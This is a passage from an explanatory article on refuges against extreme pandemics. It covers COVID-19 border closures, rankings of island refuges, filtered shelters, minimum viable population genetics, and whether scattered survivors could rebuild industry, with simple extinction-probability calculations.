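|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.1 |
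| Australia as a whole | 5,590 | 10.6 |
| Iceland | 13,724 | 12.1 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7,217 | 228 |
| United States | 19,553 | 255 |

Official counts miss many infections, and outside observers suspected China of underreporting deaths. Baum and Adams also report estimates of about 1,360 infections per 100,000 people in China, far above the official count but still only about 1/70 of the American figure. In Western Australia, about nine people had died in a population of 2.7 million.

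Both places kept trading. Western Australia depends on mining and produces more than half of Australia's exports. It was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–2020, and it continued to ship iron ore while its border was closed to most travellers. Baum and Adams call such places "open" refuges, because they limit contact with the outside world without ending it. An open refuge can support people elsewhere, but every ship and driver could bring in the infection.

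The Omicron variant showed how fragile this arrangement was. *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19* reports that Western Australia kept its border restrictions for 697 days, but Omicron was spreading there before they ended in March 2022. By then most people had been vaccinated, and the state government judged that further isolation would do more harm than good. China kept its restrictions longer, and its lockdown of Shanghai was so strict that it caused food shortages. It abandoned its policy in December 2022, and some outside estimates put the deaths that followed at more than a million.

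Baum and Adams conclude that open refuges may not work against a disease as contagious as Omicron. A deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to keep borders closed, but it could also kill or disable the staff who ran the quarantine. All these places had some warning, which they would not have if a disease spread silently.

### Which islands would make the best refuges

*The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranks 20 island states by how well they could preserve a population able to rebuild a technological society. It covers only sovereign states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, and scores them from 0 to 1 on location, population, resources and society. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.68 and Iceland 0.64, according to IFLScience's *If Disease X Hits, Study Suggests This Is Where Humanity Should Go*.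 No other country reached 0.5. Iceland's main weakness was its limited food production.

A 2021 update, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, added criteria and early results from COVID-19. The same three countries ranked highest.

COVID-19 supports the choice of New Zealand more clearly than that of Iceland. Iceland had few deaths, but about 14% of its people had recorded infections by January 2022. Infections are a better test of a refuge than deaths, because a disease that killed most of those it infected would have been a disaster there. Trinidad and Tobago, also in the top ten of the 2021 ranking, had a death rate close to that of the United States.

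*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on seven kinds of disaster, including pandemics and nuclear war, and found geographic isolation among the most common sources of resilience. It also reported that more democratic islands controlled their borders more effectively during COVID-19 and had fewer deaths, so China's success doesn't show that a refuge needs an authoritarian government. Australia was resilient to the widest range of disasters in the review, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation.

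### Protecting people where they live

Ordinary homes and workplaces could also serve as refuges if they were better equipped. In a RAND study separate from the one on AI, Patel and colleagues examined how the United States could protect its population until vaccines or treatments were ready.

One proposal for a fast-spreading airborne disease is to stockpile reusable rubber masks for workers who maintain vital services. The masks would filter both inhaled and exhaled air, so an infected worker would be less likely to infect colleagues. Air cleaners in vital workplaces would provide the equivalent of 2.5 air changes an hour. For a disease that spreads silently, the proposal adds genetic monitoring of aircraft waste and nasal swabs, so that people would know when to start using this equipment.

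A disease that persisted in the environment would be harder to handle, because people could not safely breathe unfiltered air even if they avoided everyone else. Patel and colleagues propose shelters in which fans push in filtered air and keep the pressure slightly higher than outside, so that air leaks out through any gaps instead of in. People would wear fully enclosed suits to leave. The researchers recommend building prototypes, since basic questions remain about how well the shelters and suits would work.

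In the full report (RAND, 2025), the researchers caution that the work is "not precise or conclusive". They assume a nearly ideal response, so their results suggest that the equipment could work but don't show that enough people would have it and use it in time.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* describes a filtered shelter and recommends drawing water from old aquifers, where surface contamination may take more than 100 years to arrive in significant amounts. But people probably couldn't just wait inside for mirror bacteria to disappear.

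### What has been built

Interest in purpose-built refuges rose in 2022. The research organization Rethink Priorities argued for refuges where scientists could develop treatments in relative safety, and for others meant to help civilization recover. *Apply to join SHELTER Weekend this August* (2022) invited people to Oxford to plan shelters and perhaps found an organization to build them. Horn (2022), in *Fønix*, announced a project to build shelters against biological weapons, with early support from the charity Effektiv Altruism Sverige. The project was still recruiting a team and had not yet secured funding for construction. Horn later worked with Patel on the RAND study.

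There is no public sign that anyone had completed a permanently occupied refuge of the kind Jebari describes by 2026. More conventional preparations have gone further. Baum and Adams report that Western Australia was building dedicated quarantine facilities for future outbreaks.

Delay reduces the value of any refuge. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) illustrates this with a settlement in space. Suppose that the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth is 1%, spread evenly over a century, and that a finished settlement would survive it 90% of the time. A settlement ready immediately would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.9 percentage points. One that took 30 years to become self-sufficient would reduce it by 0.63 points, because it could not help in a disaster that struck before then. The same calculation applies to a refuge on Earth.

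## Whether a small number of survivors could rebuild

If a pandemic spared a few people, they might still die out over the following decades or centuries. Or they might survive without ever rebuilding an advanced civilization, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a population could be large enough to persist but unable to rebuild industry. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from irreversible collapse for the same reason. They add that recovery does not require restoring today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable human future.

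Survivors who fail to rebuild are also more likely to die out, because a later disaster has more time to strike while they are weak. The Sociable quotes RAND's report on AI as warning that even a viable population of survivors could face a high risk of extinction for this reason.

### How few people could sustain the species

The minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist over many generations despite inbreeding and bad luck. Jebari puts it at about 80 people. Hanson uses 100 in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). Luisa Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000 in her 2020 study of whether civilizational collapse would lead to extinction. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that "a few thousand people" could revive the species, but did not explain the figure.

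The figure of 80 comes from a 2005 paper by the geneticist Jody Hey, who used DNA from Asian and Native American populations to estimate how many people founded the population of the Americas. Hey's estimate of fewer than 80 was an effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population where everyone is equally likely to breed and genetic variety is lost at the same rate as in the real one. Real groups include children, old people and adults who never have children, so the actual number of founders was probably a few times higher. In 2018 Nelson Fagundes and colleagues estimated an effective size of about 250.

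Hanson relies on Hey's paper and a 1998 study of Polynesia, and takes both to mean that about 70 people were enough. But the Polynesian study estimated that 50 to 100 women were among the founders of New Zealand's Māori population, so the whole founding group was probably about twice that size. Hanson says he chose 100 as the minimum "somewhat arbitrarily", and mentions that some estimates are as high as 10,000.

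The sizes of past founding groups also don't establish the minimum number of survivors needed to rebuild. If a group succeeded, it was large enough, but a smaller one might have succeeded too. Its success doesn't show that most groups of that size would succeed, because those that failed left no descendants to study.

Population genetics gives a more direct way to judge the danger of inbreeding. If a population has an effective size of Nₑ, chance removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic variety in each generation. The share left after t generations is:

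(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

A population with an effective size of 80 would lose about 6% of its genetic variety in ten generations, leaving its members roughly as inbred as the children of first cousins, while one with an effective size of 10 would lose 40%. A population that grew quickly would lose less. In a 2014 review, the conservation geneticist Richard Frankham and colleagues recommended an effective size of at least 100 to limit the harm from inbreeding over five generations, and at least 1,000 to indefinitely preserve a species' ability to adapt.

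Falling below such a threshold makes extinction more likely but not certain. Rodriguez points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population has higher rates of several inherited diseases, but it grew rapidly.

All these figures apply only if the survivors can meet. If a disease left only 820 people, spread in proportion to today's population, about four would be in greater Tokyo and one in London. If their resistance was inherited, some would have relatives nearby, but close relatives would add little genetic variety. A group of 820 people on one island could already be a working community. Hanson accepts that the species might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered and unable to come together.

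### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez examined three cases to assess whether humans would die out within about a generation after a catastrophe in which food, water, power and government failed nearly everywhere for more than six months.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
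| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

Much of the argument depends on the "grace period", Rodriguez's term, borrowed from the writer Lewis Dartnell, for the time when survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to produce food. Four billion survivors would use up the supplies within several months to a year, and Rodriguez expects violent competition to reduce them to between 10 and 100 million. The remaining supplies might then last up to a decade or more. For 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest goods would in theory last at least 50 years, though many would spoil first. Petrol would keep for about five years and diesel for about ten.

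Some survivors would already know how to grow their own food. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects at least 10% of them to keep access to the land and materials they need. People without survival skills might struggle, as some explorers did. The Franklin expedition's crew starved in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for centuries, and Burke and Wills died in Australia after eating a plant they did not know how to prepare safely. Rodriguez found nearly all the information such explorers had lacked in a popular survival handbook, although reading how to hunt seals would not guarantee that someone could do it.

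If 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Bands of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. This assumes that the bands are evenly spread, want to meet and have no ocean between them. Rivers, roads and abandoned cities would probably draw people together, and fires or salvaged radios could help them make contact.

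Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. The guess is careful but preliminary. Rodriguez spent about an hour on whether scattered groups would find each other and another hour on whether they would survive droughts, storms and disease.

Readers disagreed about whether the mildest case, losing half the population, would cause collapse. One argued that it would not, since the survivors could work the better half of the farmland, and food production per survivor did not break down after the Black Death. Another replied that frightened workers might stay at home and that the army could not replace them. Rodriguez's last two cases are too pessimistic in one respect, because a pandemic alone would leave buildings, tools and grain stores intact.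 But the main obstacle to producing food in both cases is severe cooling, which would pass within about ten years, whereas a disease might last longer.

### The calculation behind the optimism

Suppose that the survivors form n groups, that each group has a probability p of dying out, and that their fates are independent. Then:

chance that every group dies out = pⁿ

If 800 groups of 1,000 people each have a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% risk, it is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups that large, and at 90% the chance that all 80 die out falls to about 1 in 5,000.

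The same formula roughly reproduces Rodriguez's turning point. If survivors live in groups of 1,000 and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, extinction is more likely than not when there are fewer than about 69,000 survivors. If each group has a 90% chance of dying out, that threshold falls to about 7,000.

The formula can mislead when the groups are very small. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten and 99% of the bands died out, about 800 bands would remain. Under the formula, this would count as survival, but no band could sustain the species without joining others.

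Independence is the most important assumption, and Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between the groups' fates would make extinction more likely than the formula implies. Suppose there is a probability q that some shared cause kills every group, and that the groups are otherwise independent. Then:

chance of extinction = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of groups rises, but the total never falls below q. The results below assume each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

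| Number of groups | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45% | 45% | 48% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 5.03% |
| 8,000 | Almost zero | 1% | 5% |

With 800 groups, a 5% chance that a shared cause makes them all fail raises the risk of extinction from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 20. Adding thousands more groups barely reduces that risk.

A shared hardship could also raise the risk of extinction without killing every group. If it raised each group's chance of dying out from 90% to 99%, the chance of 80 groups all dying out would rise from about 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

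### What could make every group fail

After a pandemic, the most obvious shared cause is the disease itself. People who survived through isolation rather than resistance could still catch it. If it persisted in animals, soil or symptomless carriers, an island community might be safe only while its members stayed at home. A journey to the mainland for tools, medicine or marriage partners could bring the disease back.

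Fear of infection could keep groups apart even after the disease had gone. Rodriguez lists this among the main uncertainties in the 99.99% case, because small groups that avoided each other might all remain too small to persist. Rodriguez expects the fear to fade within years or decades, as the benefits of trade and shared labour come to outweigh the danger. It seems unlikely that thousands of groups would all refuse contact for a generation. But if healthy people could still carry the disease, refusing contact would be sensible, and a single infection could endanger a whole merged group.

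If the only survivors were on one island or in one small region, a single drought, war or new outbreak could threaten them all. The danger would be serious for a few thousand people but much smaller for New Zealand's five million. Someone could also attack the survivors deliberately. The Sociable reports that RAND considered nuclear strikes on population centres that a pathogen had spared.

Nobody has measured the probability of any of these causes. Still, accepting the simple formula's 1-in-3,000 risk of extinction makes little sense without also believing that a shared cause is much less likely than that.

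### The long way back to industry

Hanson argues that if a very small population survived, it would mostly have to repeat the stages its ancestors went through, since it might at first be too small even for farming. People might begin by hunting and gathering, take up farming when there were enough of them, and return to industry only when the farming population was large and dense. Hanson expects that once they could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, they would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

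If their population grew 1% a year, 100 survivors could become 10 million in about 1,200 years. Relearning how to specialize, trade and make complex tools would probably take longer, since each skill depends on many others.

Hanson regards even a delay of 100,000 years as minor on a cosmic scale, which is reasonable only if humanity survives the delay. Ord's argument from humanity's long survival, described earlier, puts the natural risk of extinction below 0.1% per century. At exactly 0.1%, the risk over 20,000 years would be 18%, though the true figure could be far lower. Like the survivors, early humans were few and had simple technology, so Ord's estimate should apply to the survivors fairly well.

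Fuel is a more disputed obstacle. Jebari notes that people have already used much of the easily extracted coal and oil, and thinks that rebuilding industry without it could be daunting. The solar panels in his shelter are meant to replace these fuels. Hanson argues that depletion would probably matter little, because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. But survivors could not import coal, as modern countries without it can. Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) sets out the knowledge needed to rebuild, considered charcoal and water power as substitutes in a 2015 essay. He concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

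Ord is more hopeful. He argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that what survivors would inherit, including domesticated crops and animals and the metal in ruined cities, may outweigh depletion. Reforging iron from old railings is easier than smelting it from ore. He adds that isolated peoples have established civilization independently at least seven times. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also thinks humanity would probably recover even from losing 99% of its people, but worries that burning the remaining accessible coal would make recovery harder.

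Farming and cities can arise repeatedly, as Ord's seven civilizations show, but industrial society arose only once and then spread. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued in 2006 that industrial society depended on particular cultural practices surrounding science and industry, which might never have developed anywhere if they had not developed in Europe. If Mokyr is right, isolated peoples could preserve the species and still be unlikely to rebuild an industrial civilization. Beckstead thinks people from a refuge might have better prospects, though no guarantee of success.

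The industrial revolution happened only once, but that doesn't settle whether survivors could repeat it, since Europe's may have spread before anyone else had time to start another. Unlike eighteenth-century inventors, survivors would know that engines, vaccines and electric power were possible, and could take old machines apart. But that knowledge might fade over many generations of foraging, which is one reason the number of survivors matters even far above the genetic minimum. A million farmers with libraries could skip many of the steps that 100 foragers would have to repeat.

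Farming may have depended on an unusual climate. According to *Our Hunter Gatherer future* (2019), it became possible because the past 12,000 years have been exceptionally warm and stable. A pandemic would not end that stability and would sharply reduce emissions, but survivors would still face whatever warming had already occurred.

### Modelling collapse and recovery

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, running each one 200 times. In each future, a civilization develops technology and uses up resources. It collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes, then restarts after a set period with part of its original resources. In seven of the ten futures, the civilization collapsed in every run but was still active between 38% and 91% of the time.

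The simulation can't show whether recovery would happen, because Blanco and colleagues built recovery into it. They also chose the waiting periods by judgement, not from historical data. The longest standard wait was 100 years, whereas Hanson's 20,000 years would not fit within the period they simulated. The simulation does show which assumptions matter most if recovery is possible. In most of the futures that collapsed, these were how fast a civilization used up its resources and what share of them it regained afterwards.

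Blanco and colleagues suggest raising that share with seed vaults and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. They warn that later generations might not find or understand a kit, and that knowing what a bicycle is doesn't mean knowing how to ride one.

### What risk estimates assume about survivors

Published estimates of extinction risk often reduce all of this to one number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results depend directly on the two assumptions described earlier, 10% for the deadliest biological attacks and 1 in 10,000 for research-related pandemics.

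Their estimate for terrorism shows how. They begin with a power law, a statistical pattern in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending this pattern to 5 billion deaths gives a probability of 0.000014 per attack. With one attack a year and a 10% chance that such an attack leads to extinction, the result is:

1 × 0.000014 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 per year

The risk is about 1 in 700,000 at the top of their range. If the 10% should be 0.1%, the risk is 1 in 70 million.

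An error that large is plausible, because the two ways of extending a power law that Hanson discusses give very different results. One assumes that everyone is about equally vulnerable, so stronger disasters kill more people until nobody is left. The other assumes that people's ability to survive varies widely, because of distance, health or stored supplies, so each further reduction in the number of survivors takes a much stronger disaster. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law and a population of 8.2 billion, 78% of attacks killing more than 5 billion people would kill everyone if vulnerability is equal. If it varies widely, only about 1 in 7,000 would leave fewer than 100 people alive. The chosen 10% lies between these figures, and no past disaster has come close enough to extinction to show which assumption is more accurate.

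Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but their main conclusion would hold despite a large error. They calculate that reducing the risk from research-related pandemics would cost $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved, compared with at least $250,000 for smaller biological disasters. If their 1 in 10,000 estimate were a hundred times too high, the cost would rise to between $3,100 and $160,000, still below $250,000. These figures count the lives of all future generations equally. When they discount future benefits by 5% a year, the cost is $330,000 to $16 million even without that error. With it, preventing the smaller disasters would be a cheaper way to save lives.
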